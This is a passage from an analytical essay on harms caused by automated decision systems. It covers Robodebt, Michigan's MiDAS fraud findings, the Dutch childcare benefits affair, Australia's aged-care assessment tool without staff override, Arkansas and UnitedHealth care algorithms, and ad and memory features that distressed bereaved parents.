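In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and said that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The scheme was cruel, on this account, because the government caused serious distress over a possible debt when it could have found out the truth first. This fits well with Seneca's idea of cruelty as punishment without moderation, except that many of the people punished had done nothing wrong.

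The Commission described the beginning of 2017 as the point at which the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent". The case that those responsible were indifferent is much stronger after that date. The Commission found that Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, and that he had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

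The judges' views of what officials knew changed as evidence emerged. In 2021, Murphy saw little proof that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. With these available, Beach wrote in 2026 that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had "acted in contumelious disregard of individual rights", meaning an insulting contempt for them. He thought the case for deliberate or reckless misuse of public office was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards. But the parties settled, so no court decided after a trial what each official had known.

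### Compensation up to 2026

The government withdrew the averaged debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In the first settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021, it agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. This was mainly compensation for the time people had gone without their money. The settlement paid nothing to people whose debts the government had claimed but never collected, however much distress the claim had caused.

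The second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, is worth up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can usually take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, while those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show the claim harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

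About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, so the compensation would not reduce anyone's benefit. The company that helped finance the case was still disputing its share, the A$35 million that Beach had awarded it from the compensation fund. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company had appealed, in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

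SBS News put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements (1.763 + 0.112 + 0.5485 = 2.42 billion), so most of it is money the government should never have claimed rather than money it spent. The fixed payments are modest for people who lived with a false debt for years. Some also have to gather evidence again, this time to prove that the accusation hurt them.

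### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by using software to accuse people of fraud as well as overpayment. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with information from employers. It also averaged a person's pay over the weeks of a three-month period and flagged differences from the weekly reports as suspicious.

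The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. It often sent this only to an online account, which people had little reason to check once they had found work. If the person didn't reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official making a judgment.

Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is very poor evidence of intent. An employer may have entered the wrong week, or the claimant may have misunderstood a form. An unanswered questionnaire adds almost nothing, because the claimant may never have seen it. Robodebt used people's failure to reply to establish how much they had earned, while MiDAS used it to establish intent.

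The penalties were also much heavier. A person could owe the original benefit, a penalty of four times that amount, and 12 per cent interest, so a benefit of US$1,000 could become a debt of US$5,000 before interest. The state took money from wages and tax refunds, sometimes before people knew about the accusation, and some of the accused went bankrupt.

The agency later reviewed its own decisions. In an early review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings, it found that 93 per cent were wrong, the figure people usually quote. A larger review, covering the period up to August 2015, found errors in 85 per cent of 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and in 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. The larger review therefore identified about 44,000 false findings of fraud.

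The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that staff caught some of the errors, but it doesn't show exactly how much they helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even 44 per cent was unacceptable. In Michigan a false alarm was treated as a finding of fraud, whereas one from Denmark's "Really Single" model led to an investigation. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action over the seizures.

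### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials did much more work in the Dutch case. The tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

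The model used nationality as a proxy for the risk of a wrong or dishonest claim, as some other fraud models use household size. Even if foreign parents had made more mistakes on average, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, that would be very weak evidence that a particular parent was dishonest. The score helped determine whose papers an official would inspect, though it did not decide that anyone was a fraudster. A parent under inspection was in much greater danger than one the model had not selected.

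The danger came from an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax administration could demand the whole year's allowance back. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and the mother can prove only €800 of her own €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the full €9,000. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 98 per cent of the allowance, because she had accounted for 98 per cent of the cost, and would repay €180.

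The tax administration also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. In one investigation, it stopped payments to a few hundred families before examining their individual cases. Parents who sent in documents often could not find out what was missing. The administration labelled many of them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so they could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

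Tens of thousands of parents suffered as a result. Many had debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. Some had children in care, though it is hard to establish how often the debts were the reason. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

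The table compares the three systems at the steps where the harm arose.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | Averaged pay differed from fortnightly reports | Employers' records or averaged pay differed from the claimant's reports | A high risk score, or use of a suspect childcare agency |
| What the accused had to do | Explain old income, often with payslips or bank statements | Answer a questionnaire within ten days | Prove the childcare and every payment for it |
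| What followed if they failed | A debt and sometimes a 10 per cent penalty | A fraud finding, a penalty of up to four times the sum, and interest | Repayment of up to the whole allowance |
| Part played by staff | Little, until people complained | None in many cases | Staff inspected the files and applied the rule |

### Whether the policy or the software was to blame

A defender of automation can argue that the software in these cases only carried out cruel policies. Ministers in Australia wanted savings, and Morrison had promised to be a "welfare cop". Officials chose to treat an average as proof and to make recipients disprove it. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debt of A$4,225. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina says "it is not the machine that failed" and blames people for misjudging what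 it could do.

The Dutch affair is the best evidence for this view. Its most destructive rule was an interpretation of the law that officials applied by hand and the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. If the tax administration had chosen files at random instead of using a risk model, it would have spread the burden more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but each parent it caught would still have faced the same ruinous demand.

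The argument is weaker for Robodebt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". One way to test that claim is to imagine the same policy without the software. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. At 20,000 a year, they would have needed about 43 years to get through the list. Even if a minister had wanted to pursue every case, the department could not have afforded to have staff review them all.

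The larger scale also made the accusations weaker. The Commission thought that staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments in the files they had reviewed. Automation made it easy to pursue the rest, where a mismatch was less likely to mean a debt. This was like lowering a scoring system's threshold almost to its minimum while making the consequences of a false positive worse.

Speed made the mistakes harder to stop. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, so it was contacting as many people in a week as it had once reviewed in a year. The tribunal could correct only the cases that people brought to it, so each of its roughly 29 rulings against averaging helped one person while the software went on making the same error for thousands of others. A clerk who learns of such a ruling may start to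 doubt the method, but the Commission observed in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* that the automated system would stay the same until people changed its rules.

Automation also increased the distance between the people who ran the scheme and the people it harmed. Senior managers judged success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved, so a false debt looked like a saving. Throughout 2016, their briefings to the minister left out staff concerns and system problems. This resembles the callousness Collins associated with bureaucracies. Managers can ignore suffering without software, but ignoring it is harder when their staff must interview each person before raising a debt.

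The loss of that interview probably mattered most. In the invented case, an officer who phoned the woman and asked when her job had ended would have learned within a minute that she owed nothing. Under Robodebt, she might speak to someone only after she had been accused, if she managed to get through. The department hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries when its online system failed. But by then the software had flagged her for an explanation, and the official on the phone was there to handle her complaint rather than to decide whether to accuse her.

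Involving an official does not guarantee decent treatment, as the Dutch inspectors and the 44 per cent error rate in Michigan show. Officials need time to ask questions and authority to drop a case. The policy made Robodebt cruel to each person it wrongly accused, but automation let it wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff most likely to notice. The people who designed and kept the scheme are responsible for both the policy and the automation, since they chose the software partly because it would not need staff.

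Better rules for software would therefore solve only part of the problem. The Commission recommended clearer routes to review and a body to audit automated decisions. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, accepts that such reforms give individuals more protection but argues that they do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Dutch case illustrates his point, because an auditor could have removed nationality from the risk model without changing the demand that parents repay a full year's allowance.

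## Care budgets set by a score that staff cannot change

Robodebt removed the official who could have asked one question and dropped the case. In Australia's system for funding home care, an assessor still talks to each older person but can't change the level of funding that the Integrated Assessment Tool assigns.

The tool has been mandatory since 1 November 2025 for people who apply to Support at Home, the program that pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and similar help. When the program began, its eight ongoing funding levels ranged from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year. Someone who gets too low a level may have to give up physiotherapy or move into a residential home earlier than necessary.

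### From answers to a funding level

The assessor works through set questions and one or more of 11 clinical tests, which cover areas such as walking, continence, depression and memory. The software has separate rules for the funding level and for the person's priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives.

If a₁ to aₙ are the recorded answers and *g* stands for the funding rules, the level is

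L = g(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Only the answers affect *L*. The method's main attraction is that two people with identical answers always get the same level, but this is true even when their needs differ.

Two hypothetical widows, both 84, walk indoors with a frame and dress slowly but without help. Each scores 11 points on a form that requires 12 for Level 4. One has been like this for five years, while the other was gardening two months ago and is getting worse every week. If the form does not score speed of decline, both get Level 3, worth about A$22,000 a year, instead of Level 4, worth about A$29,700. The assessor can see that the second woman will soon need much more help and can write this in the notes, but only the scored answers determine her level.

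Errors in the answers add to the problem. Each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound, according to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite. If each test gave a wrong result 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a person who took all 11 would have a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of at least one wrong result. This is a high estimate, since few people take every test and many errors would be too small to change the level. The critique's more serious point is that no studies have established how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need.

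### How assessors lost the override

Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance said assessors would be able to override the tool's results, but the government removed this option before the tool went live. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law show that the software still had an override. A new edition of the assessors' manual, due out on 31 October 2025, the day before the tool took effect, allowed assessors to use it only to recommend a short-term program, such as end-of-life care, or a residential home. They were not allowed to use it to change someone's ongoing home support, for instance from Level 3 to Level 4, which was the decision most of their clients cared about.

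The department's earlier research had not shown that the tool could work without a person making the final decision. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month pilot and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry's opinion relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision. It said its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it directly affect anyone's funding.

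The pilot data also had gaps. The incontinence and depression scales each appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the assessments, or about 660. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for those scales. Even so, the department had relatively few examples to work from when estimating how much extra care those conditions require.

Officials presented the new limits on the override as a clarification that would ensure "consistent and equitable outcomes". According to Liao, it emerged at a Senate hearing that the government had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the power. Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery* records that a Senate committee had also urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care to consider an urgent review of the wider assessment system.

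### Complaints and reviews

By April 2026, assessors, families and advocacy organisations had raised hundreds of complaints and concerns, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). The charity supports people with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement and can leave a person unable to walk or swallow within months. A form that records what someone can do today is badly suited to this disease. The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent these cases were, and on 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. The pathway helped a group with a well-known diagnosis and an organised charity, but people who decline just as fast without a single diagnosis had to wait for a broader remedy.

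One petitioner, in *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes a partner with a brain tumour who went from Level 3 of the old four-level system to Level 3 of the new eight-level one. The partner relies on physiotherapy to keep walking, and the petitioner says the partner will have to give it up. The account is unverified, but it illustrates how a level with the same number can pay for much less.

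Between November 2025 and early June 2026 the department received 989 requests to review decisions made with the tool, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. It had finalised 606 of them, and Liao gives outcomes for 541.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 | 35% |
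| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 cases in which a reviewer either upheld or changed the decision, 132, or 59 per cent, ended in a change. This high proportion isn't the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to ask for a review when they have a strong case, and some of the changes may have corrected an assessor's answers rather than the rules. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Aged Care Insite that assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026 alone, which means that well under one in a hundred people asked for a review. But many people who need home care are ill or have dementia, so the fact that they didn't ask is poor evidence that they got the right level.

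The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the bill passed the Senate although the governing Labor Party opposed it. The bill then stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate.

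### The case for a standard formula

Critics of the tool usually give too little attention to the argument for standardising care budgets. When assessors use their own judgment, two people with the same needs can get different amounts because one assessor is more generous than the other. Discretion also tends to favour people who describe their difficulties well or have a determined relative to speak up for them, whereas a formula sets the budget without regard to charm or persistence.

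The department's other main argument is that money for aged care is limited. An assessor sees one person's need but not the needs of those still waiting, and will be tempted to choose the higher level whenever the case is close. If assessors used an override to move 10,000 people from Level 3 to Level 4, at about A$7,700 each, it would cost A$77 million a year, enough to give 3,500 other people a Level 3 budget. Waiting also does serious harm. The petition cites a finding by the television program *Four Corners* that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed.

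Ministers also credit the new system with speed. In The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), Rae said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months. This compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits before. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* provides a better baseline: in October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Waits still seem to have become much shorter since then, though an average and a median aren't strictly comparable. But letting staff correct the result wouldn't change how long the assessor's visit or the calculation takes, so an override used in a small minority of cases should not lengthen the queue much.

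Health Minister Mark Butler defended the system as a clear recommendation of the Royal Commission into Aged Care. In 2021 the commission did recommend replacing the existing assessment programs with a single process, but a single process can still let assessors correct its results. Allowing overrides need not bring back the old inconsistency, because the department could require written reasons, compare how often different assessors override results, and limit how much they can change them.

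A ban on overrides may even make the results less consistent, because assessors who can't change the level can still change the answers that go into the system. An assessor who is sure that the fast-declining widow needs Level 4 could falsely record that she cannot dress herself, while a more scrupulous colleague would record the truth and leave her with Level 3. False answers also hide disagreements that overrides would have put on file for the department to examine, and they corrupt the data it would use to improve the rules.

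### The Ombudsman's report and the government's answer

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a finding of unreasonable administration because the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment and some of the tool's outcomes were unfair. The department also had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on review and auditing, which was another ground for the finding.

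In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 live trials of 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain why officials can speak of trials while critics say that nobody trialled the algorithm. The pilot tested questions and gathered data for building a classification system when the department still expected that a person might make the final decision, so it could not show what would happen once no person could do so.

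The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong level, so it can't show that the tool underfunds most people or that it is less accurate than the assessors it overrules. The case for an override is that any set of rules will produce some wrong results, and these results affect whether people can live safely and independently.

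The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, and the government accepted six. The most important recommendation was for a law letting assessment delegates, the officials who approve a person's care, substitute another decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation rather than accepting it. Rae pointed instead to an escalation pathway, already passed by Parliament, that begins on 11 January 2027. Under it, an assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, they can use what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

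The Ombudsman's proposal would require only that Level 3 was clearly wrong for the invented widow, while the government's would also require that her condition was too complex for the tool to assess. She may be an ordinary patient who is getting worse quickly. Rae acknowledged that escalation and override are "importantly different". He also claimed that there had "always been human oversight" because a person carried out every assessment. That claim is much weaker, since collecting the answers gives an assessor no authority over the result.

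Newspapers called the tool "cruel" and "inhumane". Those words are harder to justify here than they were for Robodebt, because the government is distributing scarce help rather than demanding money that people don't owe. It has also responded to some of the harm and announced an independent review of the funding and priority rules, due to report in the first half of 2027. But the department chose to remove the override, and assessors soon told it about patients whom the tool had failed. People with complex needs will have waited more than 14 months for a remedy that the department had originally promised to provide from the start. The charge of indifference is reasonable in the case of those who became much worse in that time.

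### Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander elders

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 gives people a right to an assessment that is "culturally safe, culturally appropriate, trauma-aware and healing-informed". Courts cannot enforce this right directly, but it sets a demanding standard. Ramsden argued that the person served should judge whether a service is culturally safe. If so, the department can meet the standard only by finding out what elders think of their assessments.

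The tool makes some allowance for culture by including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment among its 11 tests. Researchers developed this test with Aboriginal communities in remote Western Australia because common memory tests assume a good deal of schooling. But Taylor Fry found that assessors hardly used it in the first half of the 2023 pilot. They also neglected the standard memory test for the general population, so the problem wasn't specific to Aboriginal people. The department sent assessors a reminder partway through the pilot.

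A suitable test also can't correct for everything people leave unsaid in an interview. Earlier Australian governments took many Aboriginal children from their families, and an elder who lived through this may be reluctant to admit to a government visitor that she can't cope. She might say that she manages her meals when she means that her nieces cook them. A good assessor may realise this and ask again, but if the form still doesn't capture her situation, the assessor can't change her funding level.

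It is not known whether the tool gives Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander elders lower levels than other people with similar needs. There appear to be no public figures on how many of them ask for a review or whether they find the assessment respectful. A Senate inquiry's terms of reference include the program's effect on First Nations communities (Parliament of Australia, *Support at Home Program*). In July 2026 the government also introduced a bill for a permanent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Aged Care Commissioner (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Interim First Nations Aged Care Commissioner's report*, 2026). To learn whether the tool is fair to elders, investigators would need to compare its results with independent assessments by people the elders trust.

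### Home-care hours in Arkansas

The US state of Arkansas made a similar change a decade earlier. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid aides there to help disabled and older people at home. Nurses used their judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into 23 groups, each with its own allowance of hours. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but could no longer decide the hours.

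Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, eat and use the toilet, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week before the algorithm cut this to 32. Other people who sued the state described missing meals and sitting in soiled clothes. State officials replied that nurses' decisions had been inconsistent and that many people had gained hours under the new system. Both claims may be true, but neither explains why Dobbs lost 24 hours a week when her condition had not improved.

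Her lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas found out how such cuts could happen. An assessor had recorded that one man had no foot problems because he had lost the foot, which was literally correct but made him look healthier than he was. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly reduced people's hours, and left out some problems caused by diabetes. Nurses had visited the people affected, but the faults in the code were found only through a lawsuit.

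The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and a lower court struck down the rule behind it the following year. The reason was that the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. The courts did not decide that a formula may never set someone's care. The case is still a warning for Australia, because an investigation that doesn't check the tool's results could miss a coding error like this one.

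### Predicted recovery times at UnitedHealth

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that staff were allowed to depart from a software prediction but could not safely do so. The software, nH Predict, compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Unlike the Australian tool, which assigns a budget by fixed rules, nH Predict forecasts recovery statistically.

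The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the forecasts to stop paying for care that doctors still thought necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the company stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent roughly US$150,000 on his care over the following year. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions and says that the tool only helps to plan care.

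The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90 per cent, which news reports have often repeated. This is the share of appealed refusals that the company or a judge reversed, and the same complaint says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. As with the Australian reviews, the people who appeal probably have unusually strong cases. The reversals are good evidence that some refusals were wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

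In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The decision did not settle whether any of the allegations are true, and the parties were apparently still exchanging evidence in early 2026.

The families allege that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours on a forecast of 20 days. They say employees who departed from the forecasts risked discipline or dismissal, even when a patient plainly needed more time. If so, giving Australian assessors an override would not be enough, because the department could still discourage them from using it by setting targets to keep overrides rare.

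## Automated content choices that hurt grieving people

Software also chooses which photographs, posts and advertisements people see. An old picture or a pram advertisement can be very painful for someone whose child has just died, even though most people would scroll past it and it doesn't reduce anyone's income or care.

A company wants to show people things they will like, so its software chooses the option that scores best, based on what was popular or what similar users clicked on, and displays it without asking. The software may have no record of a death, or it may have plenty of evidence of one, such as messages of sympathy, that nobody programmed it to use. Either way, it shows a bereaved person something that would have pleased most other people.

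### A photograph in Facebook's Year in Review

In December 2014, Facebook encouraged users to share an album of their year, with a pre-written caption that called it "a great year" and thanked friends for being part of it. The software filled the album with each person's most popular posts. PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) explained that the software judged popularity by engagement and ignored circumstances.

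On 24 December 2014, Facebook showed the American web designer Eric Meyer an advertisement for its Year in Review app, with a picture of his daughter Rebecca and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" Rebecca had died that June on her sixth birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). Meyer had avoided making a Year in Review album, but the advertisement kept returning with different festive backgrounds. He knew how to hide it through a menu, but thought many people wouldn't.

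He described the experience the same day in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014). He wrote that it was "not a deliberate assault" but the result of code that works well for nearly everyone. A picture can collect likes because it is funny or because it is heartbreaking, and he accepted that software can't easily tell which. He thought it would have been wrong for a person to show him the picture, but coming from code it was "just unfortunate".

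Facebook's product manager for the feature, Jonathan Gheller, emailed Meyer an apology. HuffPost's *Facebook Apologizes To Bereaved Father For 'Year In Review'* reported that Gheller told *The Washington Post* the app had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer "grief rather than joy". Meyer then apologised to Gheller's team for the publicity. Many readers had blamed privileged young programmers who had never suffered, which Meyer called unfair in *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014). He argued that nobody knew what those programmers had lived through, and that experienced designers made the same mistake. ThinkUp, a service run by two of the most caring people he knew, had cheerfully congratulated him on his most popular link, which was to Rebecca's obituary. He blamed a habit among web designers everywhere of planning for a happy user.

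Some readers thought Meyer was too lenient on Facebook. He argues persuasively that the designers weren't callous, but a common mistake can still be easy to foresee. Many people lose a relative, a marriage or a job in any given year, and Facebook could easily have afforded to test the feature with some of them.

Meyer suggested that Facebook leave out the picture until it knew the person wanted to see photographs from the year. He also suggested asking whether they would like a preview and, if they said no, whether to ask again later or never. Neither change requires software to recognise grief. He discussed the problem with Facebook's design and content teams in 2015, and in *A “Year in Review” Review* (2015) he praised that year's version as much more careful and respectful. His opinion is well informed, but it isn't evidence of how many people the new version upset.

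### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. When she returned to social media, she still saw ads for maternity clothes and nursery goods. After she marked them as not relevant, she began to see ads for nursing bras, strollers and DVDs about getting a baby to sleep. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, the credit-monitoring company Experian also emailed her to suggest she finish registering her child for lifetime credit tracking, though she had never started.

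In an open letter to technology companies, Brockell listed the signs they could have noticed. She had searched for "baby not moving" and then posted nothing for three days, which was unusual for her. Her announcement contained the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", and her friends replied with about 200 crying faces. *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* (Kindelan, 2018) quotes her request that companies use such information to turn the advertisements off, since they had used similar information to turn them on.

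Facebook's head of advertising, Rob Goldman, pointed Brockell to a setting for hiding advertisements about parenting. The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth* (2018) noted that users could hide only two other topics at the time, alcohol and pets. Brockell found the setting unnecessarily complicated, and after she changed it she received an advertisement about adoption.

Brockell believed that the software had inferred from her clicks that she had given birth to a healthy baby. The companies didn't confirm this, but it is plausible. Paradise Vit (2025), in *Stillbirth Discourse on Instagram and X (Formerly Twitter)*, puts stillbirths at about 1 in 160 deliveries in the United States, so a system that assumed every delivery ended in a live birth would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

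An invented example shows why clicking "not relevant" might not help. Out of 16,000 deliveries, 100 are stillbirths. Suppose that 40 per cent of the bereaved mothers mark maternity advertisements as irrelevant, and so do 1 per cent of the other 15,900. That makes 40 bereaved mothers and 159 others, so the chance that a woman who clicks has lost her baby is

40 / (40 + 159) = 0.20.

The click has raised the probability of a loss from 0.6 to 20 per cent, but a live birth is still about four times as likely. Software that acts on the most likely explanation will therefore send all 199 women advertisements for strollers. The company should also consider the consequences, and stop sending the advertisement if it does a bereaved mother more than four times as much harm as it does another mother good. It probably does little good, since a woman with a new baby can easily find a stroller herself,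 so the company should stop long before it is sure of a loss.

### What people report after pregnancy loss

Miscarriage is much more common than stillbirth and ends about 15 per cent of recognised pregnancies, according to *Communal Load Sharing of Miscarriage Experiences*. But some pregnancy apps gave users no way to record one. In a 2021 article for the University of Michigan School of Information, the researcher Nazanin Andalibi quoted a woman who could not stop her app from comparing her baby's current size to a fruit. Developers could have predicted this problem by looking up the miscarriage rate.

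More recent studies describe a wider struggle to control what appears on screen. *Sharing, Support-Seeking, and Managing Safety* (2025) used an online survey and interviews to study 92 people who had lost a pregnancy. They worked to find helpful material and to share their stories only with people they trusted, but had trouble managing what algorithms showed them. In her doctoral thesis, *A qualitative examination of safety needs and support-seeking* (2025), Stephanie Murphy drew on three studies with 116 participants in total and stressed people's need for autonomy.

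Hiding everything about pregnancy or babies from bereaved parents would be a mistake, though, because it could remove posts that help them. In *Sharing Loss Online*, Sternbaum, Powell and Davis (2026) interviewed 13 women in Australia who had sought informal support online after a stillbirth. The women found distressing material and painful comparisons, but they also valued the connection and sense of safety that online support gave them.

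All these studies relied on volunteers who used online platforms, so they can't establish how common the distress is. A 2023 poll for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives a rough idea for users of period and fertility apps. Over half believed they had seen more baby or fertility advertisements since signing up. Some liked them, but 17 per cent found them distressing. The poll wasn't limited to bereaved people, and users may have been wrong about seeing more of these advertisements.

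### How a good average hides the harm

A company that looks only at average satisfaction can miss serious harm. As an illustration, suppose a million people see a year-end album, and 99.5 per cent are pleased while 0.5 per cent are badly hurt. That is 5,000 people. If everyone who is pleased gives the album 5 out of 5 and everyone who is hurt gives it 1, the average is

(0.995 × 5) + (0.005 × 1) = 4.98.

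Now suppose the company first asks people whether they want to see the album. The 5,000 say no, avoid the shock and give the feature a 3. But a tenth of the other users find the question slightly annoying and give the feature a 4 instead of a 5. The average drops to 4.89, so a company that compares the versions by average rating will keep the one that hurts 5,000 people. On this scale, a grieving parent's shock lowers the total by four points, the same as mild annoyance in four other people.

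Engagement can be an even worse measure, because if a father stares at a photograph of his dead daughter, the software may record only that he looked at it for a long time. Someone upset by the album is also likely to be upset by a birthday reminder or a Mother's Day promotion, so the harm tends to fall repeatedly on the same people. Companies should therefore count severe harm separately and look for it before they release a feature.

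### Settings that let people refuse

The simplest remedy is to first ask people whether they want to see the content, as Meyer proposed. This works even if the company knows nothing about their lives. The question can itself remind someone of a loss, but much more mildly than an unexpected photograph would.

Facebook also lets people exclude particular dates and people from its reminders of old posts. This helps with a known anniversary, but the mourner has to find the setting before the next reminder arrives. Turning a dead person's profile into a memorial stops birthday reminders to their friends, but it can't help people mourning someone who never had an account, such as a six-year-old or a stillborn baby.

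Advertising controls should be more useful to parents like Brockell, but they may not work well. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested Facebook's "See less" control, which is supposed to show users fewer advertisements about a chosen topic. For the parenting topic, they recruited 110 parents of young children, 46 of whom marked "See less". They asked parents who had seen no parenting advertisements to visit baby-product websites, to imitate continued browsing. The table gives the average share of advertisements that were about parenting, with loosely related ones counted as half.

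| Group | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use the control | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Marked "See less": women aged 25 to 45 | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| Marked "See less": everyone else | 18.7% | 4.1% |

The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The control may still have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect, since each person supplied at most 22 advertisements. The last two rows are more worrying, because women aged 25 to 45 are most likely to need the control after losing a pregnancy. The difference between those rows was only weakly significant after a statistical correction (*p* = 0.085).

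Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta, Facebook's owner, designed the control for an older system, in which advertisers chose people by listed interests. AI now selects much of the audience from people's behaviour, so there may be no "parenting" label to switch off. The researchers couldn't see which advertisements Meta had targeted in this way. They collected their data in early 2024, but Marketplace's *The algorithm knows you have a baby, and it will exploit that* (2026) reported that advertisers still use data to target expectant mothers.

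### Whether software should look for grief

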